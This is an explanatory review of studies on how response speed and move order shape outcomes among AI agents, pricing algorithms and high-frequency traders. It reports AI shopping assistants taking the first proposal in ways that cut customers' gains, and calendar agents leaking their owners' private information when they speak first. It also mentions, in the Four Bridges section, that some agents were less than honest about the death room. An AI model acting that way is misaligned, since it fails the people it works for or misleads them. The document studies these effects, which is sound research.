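Bansal and colleagues tested whether AI assistants' purchases depended on the order of search results and the order in which businesses made proposals. When they moved three identical businesses around in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The order of proposals mattered far more. In 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the market, assistants bought from the business that made the first proposal, and they rarely bought from the third.

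Bansal and colleagues describe agents' preference for the first proposal they receive as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The weakest preference falls below that range. GPT-4.1, choosing among contractors, took the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

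These ratios compare early proposals with late ones, so they don't directly measure how the assistant weighs speed against quality. If the proposals were as alike as the businesses in the search test, customers lost nothing when the assistant took the first one, and speed only decided between equivalent offers. An experimenter could measure how much the assistant values speed by lowering the price of the later proposals step by step until it waits for them.

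Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that the habit of accepting early proposals leaves customers worse off. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that longer lists lead assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept those businesses' proposals because they arrive early. But the models may also just handle longer lists less well.

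The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and it is unclear whether current ones still take the first offer. Bansal and colleagues found the bias in both proprietary and open models, so they suspected a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time. The market's code is public, so anyone can repeat the test.

They also warn of an arms race in response speed, which would be a conflict among the sellers. If three restaurants all pay to answer twice as fast, the same one still answers first, and all three have spent money for nothing. However, the simulated businesses could not learn or invest, so the experiment measured the reward for speed but not whether a race would follow.

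### Speaking first in a discussion

The order in which agents move can matter even without time pressure. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three language models, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, debate 798 multiple-choice questions. Each model spoke once in each of four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. For each of ten pairings of a weaker and a stronger model, they ran one set of debates with the stronger model speaking first and another with it speaking last.

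To measure influence, Xu and colleagues also had each model answer the questions alone. They then looked at questions on which the two sides had disagreed and one side's answer had prevailed. On these questions, the stronger model's answer prevailed 79.84 per cent of the time when that model spoke first and 58.83 per cent when it spoke last. Accuracy over all the questions was 68.78 per cent when the stronger model spoke first and 66.43 per cent when it spoke last.

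Accuracy changed much less than influence. About 45 per cent of questions were disputed, so a 21-point shift on those questions means that the stronger side's answer prevailed on about 9 more questions in every 100. The group got only 2.3 more in every 100 right, because sometimes the weaker model had been correct or both had been wrong. Even in the worse order, the group scored higher than the stronger model working alone, which got 62.32 per cent.

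Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable partly offset the disadvantage of speaking last, raising its influence by 9.55 points and the group's accuracy by 1.64 points. This worked because all three models shared the goal of answering correctly. Between agents with rival owners, the same instruction could produce the kind of stubborn follower that causes collisions in the game of Chicken.

Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents formed their views independently, and the views that the others read later had more influence than those they read earlier. When agents speak in turn, the first speaker has an additional advantage because it shapes what the others go on to say.

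Speaking first can also give away information. In Zou, Yao and colleagues' *CalBench* (2026), five assistants each manage a private calendar with 16 slots. They must schedule five meetings, each with three participants, while moving as few existing commitments as possible. The assistants exchange messages before booking, and a meeting succeeds only if all three participants book the same slot.

After each meeting, Zou and colleagues asked every agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted changes towards the truth as lost privacy. After they subtracted a fixed allowance for necessary communication, first speakers had given away 4.71 slots' worth of information per meeting, and later speakers 3.78. The difference was statistically significant for six of the seven models. The first speaker often has to propose times or rule them out before it sees how much the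 others will reveal.

First speakers did not have to move more of their owners' commitments, though. Their average cost above the best possible schedule was 1.84, against 1.86 for later speakers, a difference that was not detectable in a paired test. The assistants were cooperating, so none had a reason to exploit what it had learned. A rival in a price negotiation would have a reason, so the extra disclosure might cost the first speaker money.

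### When the game does not wait

A model that thinks for longer may choose better but act on outdated information. Pan, Li and colleagues measured this trade-off in *The World Won't Wait* (2026) with RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six single-player games, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a menu of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for each response, but when the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, compared with 13.51 for Jev.

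In one game of Snake, a model chose to turn left, which was safe on the board it was given. Its answer took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the turn took effect, the snake was one square further down, and it hit a deadly obstacle.

The fastest models did not do best either. One that answered in a quarter of a second averaged 7.42 points, while the model with the highest average, 16.62, took 0.82 seconds. Pan and colleagues raised scores further by having the slow thinking done between games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried corrections in paused copies of the games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. Jev then played alone, and its average rose to 24.19. Brown and MacKay's fast seller divides the work between owner and program in a similar way.

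RealtimeBench has no opponents, so it measures how slowness affects an agent's own performance but not how it affects others. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put four agents into a shooting game, either as a team collecting coins or as rivals trying to be the last survivor. In one version, the game waited at every step until all the agents had answered. In the fastest live version, it advanced every 40 milliseconds, whether or not they had answered. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

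| Model | Median latency | Team, game waits | Team, live | Rivals, game waits | Rivals, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

About 81 steps passed while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced one answer. The share of its shots that hit a target fell from 82 to 23 per cent, because targets had moved by the time it fired. In the team game, a simple rule-based program that answered almost instantly scored 0.34 in live play, more than any of the language models.

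Speed still did not decide who won, as the slowest of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest score against live rivals. The small, fast models scored slightly better live than when the game waited for their moves, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to their stronger opponents playing worse. Because the agents compete to be the last survivor, one agent's loss is largely another's gain, so these scores cannot show whether latency makes the rivals worse off as a group.

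Late actions, rather than poor coordination, probably caused most of the collapse in the team game. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also fell from 0.93 to 0.16 when it played a similar level alone.

### A game in which speed hardly mattered

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room, 1 point each to two agents that share it, and nothing to three or more. An agent that enters the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent is told which room that is, and the others do not know that anyone has been told. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then have another 35 seconds in which they can vote for a room. Each vote is final, and all the agents see it immediately.

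The clock kept running while the eight models chose their moves. GPT-5.6 Terra was the fastest, with a median latency of 2.4 seconds and a median of 13 turns per game. Grok 4.6 was the slowest, at 8.7 seconds and 4 turns. Yet faster models did not consistently enter the death room less often. Among agents without the secret, the fastest model entered it in 33 per cent of its games, the second fastest in 25 per cent and the slowest in 39 per cent. Agents with the secret got a food room to themselves in 86 to 100 per cent of games, with no pattern by speed.

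The rules help explain this, because even the slowest model had time to speak and vote, and an agent could wait for others to commit before it chose. The decisive advantage was knowing which room to avoid. The effect of speed is also hard to separate from that of a model's other traits in these figures, because GPT-5.6 Terra was both the fastest model and by far the most honest about the death room. Casey and colleagues note that separating the two would require comparing individual games played by the same model.

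At least one agent entered the death room in 94 per cent of games, which wasted points. The four agents can score 6 points between them if all avoid it and only two share a room, but at most 5 if one of them enters it. The agent that would otherwise have had to share gained from the victim's mistake, so this was not a conflict in the strict sense.

### How the test program sets the order

Each of these experiments uses a *harness*, the program that passes observations to the models and carries out their choices. The harness determines what counts as being first, often as a side effect of how its designers handled waiting.

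| How the harness handles time | Who acts first | Cost of a slow answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls on agents in a fixed order | Whoever the program calls first | None | Xu and colleagues; Zou and colleagues |
| Waits for the slowest agent | Nobody, within a step | None to the slow agent, while faster ones sit idle | Wang and colleagues, when the game waits |
| Lets the clock run | Whoever answers first | Lost turns and outdated actions | Casey and colleagues; Wang and colleagues, live version |

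A test that waits for the slowest agent at each step makes all the agents move simultaneously, no matter how much their speeds differ. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would behave on an open network.

In *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), one model can see a bomb and another has the manual for defusing it. Experimenters can leave the game's clock running or pause it. With the clock paused, each turn by the first model takes three seconds off the countdown, however long the model thinks. No model defused a bomb with the clock running, although nine out of ten pairs of people did. But models also struggled with a one-puzzle bomb when they had unlimited time to think, so slowness was not their only problem.

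Smaller rules also matter, such as what happens while a model is thinking and whether late answers count. In ROAR, a character stands still while its model thinks, but in RealtimeBench the last command stays in force, so Mario keeps running towards the enemy. In Four Bridges, the harness accepted votes for 45 seconds after the announced deadline without telling the agents. In a separate set of games, Casey and colleagues used a model that averaged 18 seconds per response. It voted after the deadline in 15 of 49 games, and the harness counted all those votes. Under a strict deadline, the model would have scored −1 in each of the 15 games, and speed would have looked far more important.

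### Deals that both sides miss

The clearest example of both sides losing comes from a negotiation with a time limit. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a model play a hiring manager and a job candidate. They bargained over several issues, such as salary, bonus and start date. Each side gave the issues different weights, so some packages were better for both. The agents took turns, and each could accept the latest offer, make another or walk away. Each message used time at a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, so an average message of 93 words took 37 seconds.

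The same model, GPT-5.1-chat-latest, produced very different results under different limits:

| Limit | Share of negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 minutes, stated once at the start | 4% |
| The same, with the remaining time shown at every turn | 32% |
| 5 to 9 turns | 98–100% |

A shortage of turns doesn't explain the failures to agree. Pairs that knew only the total time exchanged 6.7 messages on average, while a limit of five messages was enough for 99 per cent of pairs to agree. The countdown made agents far more willing to accept offers but didn't change what they offered. The charge for speaking time doesn't explain the failures either, because without it the countdown still raised the share of pairs reaching a deal under a 30-second limit from 1 to 84 per cent.

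A vague reminder to act with urgency worked even better than the countdown. In follow-up tests, Sehgal and colleagues told the agents to estimate the elapsed time themselves before each move. This raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's share of deals from 1.7 to 35.7 per cent, a larger increase than the countdown produced, but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 16.3 to 14.3 per cent. Results for other models also varied widely. GPT-4.1 closed 45 per cent of deals without a countdown and 72 per cent with one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none in either condition.

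Nearly all pairs of GPT-5.1-chat-latest agreed under turn limits, so acceptable deals existed, and the timed pairs failed to reach them. That failure fits the broad definition of conflict, even though nobody made a threat. Payne also set crisis deadlines in turns, and GPT-5.2 responded to them by escalating. Models may notice a limit in turns more readily than one in seconds, but whether they then settle or attack seems to depend on what the game rewards.

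The two negotiators were equally fast, so they failed because they misjudged a shared clock, not because they were racing each other. A visibility lag could lead to collisions when agents differ in speed and make binding, incompatible demands, but none of these experiments combines those conditions. Four Bridges comes closest because its votes are final and public, but two agents that choose the same food room still get a point each. A direct test would slow down one of two copies of the same model, let both claim a prize they cannot share, penalise them if both claim it, and count the collisions.

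## Retail pricing when one seller reacts faster

None of the experiments with language models let agents of unequal speed make binding demands on each other. Pricing software in shops and petrol stations comes close to this every day. Brown and MacKay's 2025 model gives a way to calculate how much a fast seller gains by coercing a slower one, and who pays for it. Data from online retailers and two national petrol markets allow a partial test of the model.

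### How the fast seller gets its way

In the main numerical example, two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. A firm that charges *p* while the other charges *q* sells 1 − 0.75*p* + 0.5*q* units, so it sells less when it raises its own price and more when the other firm raises its price. If both set prices simultaneously, each charges 1.00 and earns 0.75. If they collude perfectly, each charges 2.00 and earns 1.00.

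One of the firms now gets a pricing program, which the model describes with two numbers:

- **Speed.** This is α, the share of each period left once the program has reacted. Only relative speed matters, so a program that needs 15 minutes against a rival that reprices hourly has the same α, 3/4, as the earlier one that faced a weekly rival.
- **Commitment.** γ is the probability, at the start of each period, that the firm is still bound by its old pricing rule. Brown and MacKay multiply it by β, the value the firm puts today on a unit of profit one period later. If βγ is 0.9, the later periods in which the old rule still binds count nine times as much as the current one.

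The firm picks a target price for itself and another for its rival. Its program starts each period at the firm's own target and stays there if the rival has posted its target price. If the rival has posted anything else, the program switches to the price that earns the firm the most in response, which is (2 + *q*)/3 in the example. This punishment is mild, since any firm that cared only about its current profit would do the same.

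The rival also cares only about its profit in the current period, and it will post its target price only if no other price would earn it more. For every other price, this must hold:

profit at the target ≥ (1 − α) × profit at the other price before the program reacts + α × profit at the other price afterwards.

The firm chooses the pair of targets that earns it the most among those that satisfy this condition. The table shows the results for the extreme values of speed and commitment. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they pay, follows from the same demand formula.

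| Program reacts instantly | Rule is permanent | Prices (program's owner, rival) | Owner's profit | Rival's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| No | Yes | 1.14, 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 2.11 |
| Yes | No | 1.05, 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 2.11 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.93, 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Perfect collusion | | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

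Prices roughly double when one seller has both advantages, but they rise by no more than 14 per cent when it has only one, which makes it an ordinary leader or follower.

To see why, suppose the owner were bound to a price of 1.93 but could not react. The rival would charge 1.31 and earn 1.29, leaving the owner with 0.40. Now suppose the owner could react instantly but could also rewrite its rule at any time. If the rival posted 2.15, the owner would do best to drop its price to 1.38, earning 1.44 instead of 1.21 and leaving the rival with 0.17. The rival can foresee this, so it would never post 2.15.

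An owner with both advantages can punish a rival's low price and can be trusted not to exploit a high one. The rival's best alternative to charging 2.15 is to charge 1.14, and the program immediately responds with 1.05. The rival then earns 0.76, the same as it earns by charging 2.15.

The coerced rival earns about 0.01 more than it would with simultaneous moves, whereas the follower in Chicken ends up worse off. Buyers lose about 1.28 in surplus, while the two sellers together gain only 0.47. The remaining 0.8 is lost because people buy less at the higher prices.

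A slower program gives its owner less power. If the program takes a quarter of the period to react, a rival facing the targets in the table could charge about 1.19, sell cheaply until the program reacted, and average 0.89 over the period, so the owner would have to offer the rival better terms. With a permanent rule, the owner earns more than its share of collusive profits once α exceeds about 0.5, and the rival's price rises above the collusive level once α exceeds about 0.8. When α is below about 0.4, the slower rival earns more than the owner.

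The result holds under several changes to the assumptions. If the program instantly matches the rival's price instead of undercutting it, both firms end up at the collusive price. If the rival cares about future profits, the coercive outcome is still an equilibrium, though it may no longer be the only one. Adding competitors weakens the effect slowly. Against ten slower rivals, a program with full speed and commitment still keeps prices 18 per cent above the competitive level.

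### A rival that doesn't know the program exists

In an extension, Brown and MacKay drop the assumption that the rival understands the rule it faces. The rival now sees only its own prices and profits. If its last price increase raised its profit, it raises the price again, and if profit fell, it reverses direction. Two firms that learn this way and price simultaneously end up at the competitive price of 1.00.

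The owner now uses a simpler rule and charges a fixed fraction of the rival's price. When the program reacts instantly, the most profitable fraction in the example is about 92 per cent. If the rival cuts its price by 10 cents, the program cuts its own by about 9 cents, so the rival gains less than two fifths of the extra sales it would have gained against a fixed price. To the rival, customers seem hardly to care what it charges. The rival therefore keeps raising its price to 1.73, where it earns about 0.87 and the program's owner earns about 1.07.

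In one simulation with an α of 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods, or less than half a year if the rival reprices weekly. When demand varied randomly, prices settled at the same level on average.

A rule of always charging 8 per cent less than a competitor looks like vigorous competition, because a customer who compared the two shops would find one consistently cheaper. An authority that looked only for threats or agreements would find neither.

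All these results come from a model. MacKay told the news station WTOP (*What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more expensive?*, 2026) that the research did not examine which companies use the practice or how it has affected their customers, though he thought it quite possible that it occurs in several industries.

### Price gaps at five online retailers

The allergy medicines described earlier give some idea of how real sellers differ in speed. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens for about 18 months in 2018 and 2019, and replaced the retailers' names with letters. The slower a retailer was to update its prices, the more it charged for identical products:

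| Retailer | How often it can change prices | Average price compared with retailer A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | — |
| B | Within the hour | 7% higher |
| C | Daily | 10% higher |
| D | Weekly | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly | 33% higher |

Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which retailer D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have but did not, to test whether the fast retailers were reacting to the slow ones. In the three days after a change by D, retailer A changed its price for the same product 13 per cent more often than usual, and B did so 34 per cent more often. Neither changed its price more often than usual in the two days before, which suggests that they were not simply responding to the same news sooner than D.

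The response took about two or three days, although both retailers could change prices within the hour. Against a rival that reprices weekly, that delay corresponds to an α between 0.57 and 0.71. So a retailer's effective speed may depend more on how quickly it gathers and processes its rivals' prices than on how quickly it can post its own.

Brown and MacKay fitted a model with unequal speeds to the data and estimated that, compared with all five retailers pricing simultaneously, unequal speeds raise average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, and lower consumer surplus by 4 per cent. The model assumes the mechanism whose effect it measures, so these figures show how large the effect would be if the theory is right.

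The price gaps could have other causes. For example, slower retailers might pay more for shipping. Brown and MacKay tested this using products sold in identical packaging but with different numbers of tablets, which let them separate out the part of the price that is fixed per package. They found that shipping and distribution costs were not the main reason for the gaps. They could not rule out that the slower retailers have customers who care less about price. A retailer with such customers would charge more anyway and have less reason to invest in faster software.

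The price gaps also don't show which kind of leadership is occurring, because the faster firm charges less both when it merely follows its rival and when it coerces it.

### An Australian chain that lost sight of its rivals

A legal settlement in Australia provides a better test because it changed one company's reaction speed but barely changed the others'. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) studied its effect on petrol prices in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*.

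Australia's five largest petrol retailers subscribed to a service called Informed Sources, which collected each member's prices from all its stations every 15 or 30 minutes and passed them on to the other members. Drivers could not see the data. In 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission alleged that the retailers used the service to propose price rises and to punish those who did not follow. Under a settlement reached in December 2015, Coles, one of the five retailers, agreed to leave the service when its contract expired the following April, which the commission called an extremely positive step for competition.

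After Coles left, Informed Sources sent people to drive past its stations and record the prices. Within two months they were covering 98 stations in Melbourne. So the other four retailers could still see most of Coles's prices every day, while Coles could no longer follow theirs in nearly as much detail.

In the 2023 manuscript of the study, Byrne and colleagues use a simple model to predict what should follow. Two sellers stand at opposite ends of a street, and *t* is the cost to a customer of travelling its whole length. If the sellers set prices simultaneously, each charges *t* more than its costs. If one has to commit first because it can't see the other's price, it charges 1.5*t* above cost, and the other seller, which can see and respond, charges 1.25*t*. Both earn more than before, but the seller that can see gains most. The changes in Melbourne resembled these predictions:

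| | Model: seller that commits first | Coles | Model: seller that responds | The other four retailers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Up by 0.5*t* | Up by 5.9 cents a litre | Up by 0.25*t* | Up by 3.4 cents a litre |
| Profit | Up 12.5% | Up 4% | Up 56% | Up 38–77% |

The margins were about 50 per cent higher than before. Byrne and colleagues estimate that the settlement raised the retailers' combined profits by 33 million Australian dollars a year. The profit figures are less certain than the margins because the researchers had to estimate each station's sales, which are secret. Market shares, for example, come from surveys in which fewer than 200 Melbourne households named their usual retailer. In these surveys, Coles's share fell from 44 per cent in 2015 to 30 per cent in 2017.

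Petrol prices in Melbourne move in cycles. All the retailers raise their prices sharply within a few days, then undercut each other daily in a small price war until almost no profit is left and the cycle starts again. After Coles left the service, it waited longer before undercutting, and made about 0.5 price cuts in the first tenth of each cycle instead of 1.7. It also stopped cutting when its margin reached 5.5 cents a litre, rather than about zero as before. The other retailers changed prices as often as before but in smaller steps, and the cycles became longer.

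Leaving the service made Coles more profitable, yet no retailer had left voluntarily. In the model, a seller gains a little if it stops observing competitors' prices, but it gains far more if a competitor does so instead. Each retailer therefore had a reason to wait for another to leave, much as both players in matching pennies prefer to move second.

This is the strongest field evidence that unequal timing raises prices, but it rests on a comparison over time. Prices changed similarly in Sydney, so the effect was not limited to Melbourne, but that leaves no unaffected city for comparison. If Coles had adopted a new national pricing strategy for other reasons in early 2016, prices might have changed in much the same way. Coles's prices also began to diverge in March, a month before its contract expired. Byrne and colleagues suggest that Coles may have lost access to the data before it stopped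 supplying its own. Three of the authors had worked on the case, two for the authority and one for 7-Eleven, another of the retailers.

Collusion could also explain part of the increase, because Coles and its competitors raised the peaks of their price cycles by about the same amount, 3 cents a litre. But collusion usually depends on members being able to detect cheating quickly, so the authority expected prices to fall once Coles lost that ability. Coles also changed its prices less often, with no matching drop among its rivals, which fits the timing explanation better.

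The coercion model assumes that one seller becomes faster, but the settlement made one slower. There is also no evidence that the four faster retailers followed a rule designed to punish Coles. The changes fit ordinary price leadership, in which the slow seller raises its price because it knows the others will partly match the increase.

### German stations with equally fast software

Evidence from German petrol stations, however, suggests that unequal speed alone is not enough to raise prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that stations in markets with two or three competitors earned higher margins only if all of them adopted pricing software. If unequal speed were enough, margins should also have risen where only some stations adopted it.

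The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software, because the stations did not disclose it. According to Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary of the work, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly around the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

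A station that was already becoming more profitable might also have been more likely to buy pricing software. To account for this, the team used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, on the assumption that head offices help to pay for the software. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent overall. In small markets where every station adopted, margins were almost 40 per cent higher than in those where none did. Stations in the markets with full adoption also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

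The German result resembles Friedman and Oprea's laboratory experiment, in which students cooperated when both could respond quickly to a betrayal. A station gains little from cutting its price if every other station can respond within minutes. Brown and MacKay think the German result may reflect either collusion or commitment on both sides. In their 2023 model, two equally fast firms can keep prices above the competitive level, and even at the collusive level, if each commits to a simple rule based on the other's price. Equal speed therefore doesn't guarantee low prices when the firms' pricing programs react to one another.

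### Programs that learn while taking turns

In the German and Australian markets, people chose the software and could oversee its prices. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), by contrast, simulates reinforcement-learning programs that take turns setting prices and learn on their own by trial and error. With only a few prices to choose from, the programs learned to hold prices at a collusive level. As the number of available prices grew, they increasingly settled into price cycles, with the average still above the competitive level. In a theoretical model by Lamba and Zhuk (2026), sellers that commit to algorithms and alternate their moves also sustain high prices.

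Similar programs also reach high prices when they move simultaneously, so these results do not show that taking turns causes high prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes earlier simulations of Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the sellers typically captured about 70 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. In the paper's own tests of two other learning methods in the same kind of game, prices fell to the competitive level. But the paper also proves that some programs with similar performance guarantees can reach arbitrarily high prices. The learning method can therefore matter at least as much as the order of moves.

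Q-learning also may not behave this way in a real shop. *Artificial Collusion* finds that it learns to collude only over periods too long to matter to the firm using it. Brown and MacKay note that it can take hundreds of thousands of rounds, compared with about 20 for the naive rival in their simulation.

### Who pays when the price war stops

Together, these studies suggest that a lasting difference in speed between sellers leads to fewer price wars and higher prices for buyers. The Australian evidence supports both effects, and the online retailers' prices are consistent with them, but the German results suggest that equal speed matters more in some markets.

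High prices alone are weak evidence of unequal timing, because several other mechanisms also produce them. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues show that two programs can reach nearly monopoly prices while pricing simultaneously, even though neither contains a threat. According to *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, programs that are certain to reach competitive prices eventually can still keep prices high during a long transition. A seller may also predict how others' software will react. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, discusses a US government lawsuit which alleges that Amazon built a tool called Project Nessie to predict when competitors would follow its price increases. On that account, Amazon did not need to threaten its rivals, because their programs followed its increases anyway.

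An investigator could separate some of these explanations by changing only one seller's reaction time. If unequal speed is keeping prices high, they should fall when a slow seller catches up, provided neither seller's program is tied to the other's price. If the sellers are colluding, letting the slow seller see its rivals' prices sooner should help keep prices high. Intent is harder to establish. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) warns that a regulator may be unable to distinguish a seller that prices naively from one that is manipulating the market, and concludes that rules would have to cover both.

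Slower sellers have little reason to object to the difference in speed. In the coercion model, the slow firm earns slightly more than it would if both firms moved at the same time, and Coles's estimated profits rose even as it lost customers. Pressure to equalise speeds would have to come from buyers or from whoever sets the rules of the market, and buyers usually cannot see how quickly each shop's software reacts.

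An online marketplace could set such rules, since it can limit how often sellers change their prices and which software they use, but it may not want equal speeds either. Brown and MacKay calculate what speed and commitment a platform would choose for one seller. If the platform valued buyers' surplus at least as much as sellers' profits, it would give that seller no advantage in either. If it valued buyers' surplus half as much as sellers' profits, it would give the seller a small speed advantage, with an α of 0.23, and substantial commitment. A platform that cared only about sellers' total profits would choose an α of nearly 0.8. If it ran its own shop in competition with outside sellers and cared only about that shop's profits, it would give the shop the fastest program and a permanent rule.

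## Financial exchanges: speed races, crashes and changed rules

A shop with fast pricing software gains because a slower rival cannot respond for hours or days. On a stock exchange, the first order may arrive only a few millionths of a second before the next, but it gets the whole profit. Trading firms therefore race each other even when they are equally fast.

### How shared news becomes a race

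Most exchanges run a *continuous limit order book*, a list of standing offers to buy and sell that anyone can accept at any moment. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Firms called *market makers* keep offers to both buy and sell on the list. They earn the *spread*, the gap between their buying and selling prices.

Suppose a share is worth £10.00, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. It earns £10 from each investor who trades 1,000 shares with it. Then a related price moves on another exchange, and ten trading firms, including the market maker, learn at the same instant that the share is now worth £10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at £10.01, and the other nine firms send orders to buy at that price. If one of those orders arrives before the cancellation and the other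 orders, the firm that sent it makes £40.

Since all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time. It loses £40 in the other nine cases, or £36 on average. Traders call this *sniping*, and economists call it *latency arbitrage*. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, puts the market maker's chance of losing at (N − 1)/N when N firms are equally fast. A firm can win without private information, because the exchange has to process one message before the others.

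The market maker recovers its losses from investors. If four investors trade between one jump in the price and the next, it collects £40 from them and loses £36, which leaves £4. Each sniper also averages £4, a tenth of the £40 prize, so no firm gains by changing roles. More generally, if prices jump by *J* and *k* investors trade per jump, half the spread, *h*, settles where

*kh* = *J* − *h*, or *h* = *J*/(*k* + 1).

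This formula doesn't include the number of firms or their speed. If every firm became a thousand times faster, investors would still pay a spread of 2p, but the firms would have paid for the equipment. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each has to keep up or it will lose every race, even if it is only slightly behind. New firms join until the cost of speed uses up the £40.

### What the races cost

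Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that continuous trading inherently creates such opportunities and that competition does not remove them. Their evidence comes from a fund traded in New York and a futures contract traded in Chicago, both of which follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The two prices move together almost perfectly over an hour or a minute, but hardly at all over a few milliseconds, so a fast trader can buy whichever is briefly cheaper and sell the other.

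An earlier draft, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), counted about a thousand of these opportunities a day, worth some $75 million a year, or roughly $300 each. Their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per unit traded hardly changed, as one would expect if speed decides who gets the profit but not how large it is. In 2010 a company finished a $300 million cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links soon made it obsolete.

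These figures cover a single pair of assets. Measuring races across a whole market is harder because ordinary trading records leave out orders that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange concerning shares in 350 large companies, including failed requests. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015.

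| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Races per stock among the 100 largest companies | 537 a day, about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5–10 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume in those stocks | 22% |
| Value of an average race | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Estimated fall in the cost of trading if races ended | 17% |

In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but finished processing first, because processing times inside the exchange vary a little.

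The races in the hundred largest stocks are worth £2 each, or roughly £27 million a year in total. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total for the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, assuming that other exchanges resemble London in the autumn of 2015. Averaged over all trading, the races cost 0.0042 per cent, or 42p on a trade of £10,000. Budish points out that ordinary investors therefore have little reason to complain, while the few firms in the race have billions of dollars to defend.

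The races also move money from slower traders to faster ones. The top six firms made about 80 per cent of the trades that accepted an outdated offer but had posted only 42 per cent of the offers accepted, so the other traders were mostly on the losing side.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash involved many fast programs, but it did not start with a race. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The report's account starts with a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, that used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to protect its shares against a fall in the market.

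| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling contracts worth $4.1 billion in all |
| About 2:42 | The price of the E-mini starts to fall steeply |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to under 1% of their morning level, and the exchange pauses trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
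| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program would sell 9,000 in the next minute instead of 1,800. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean that traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

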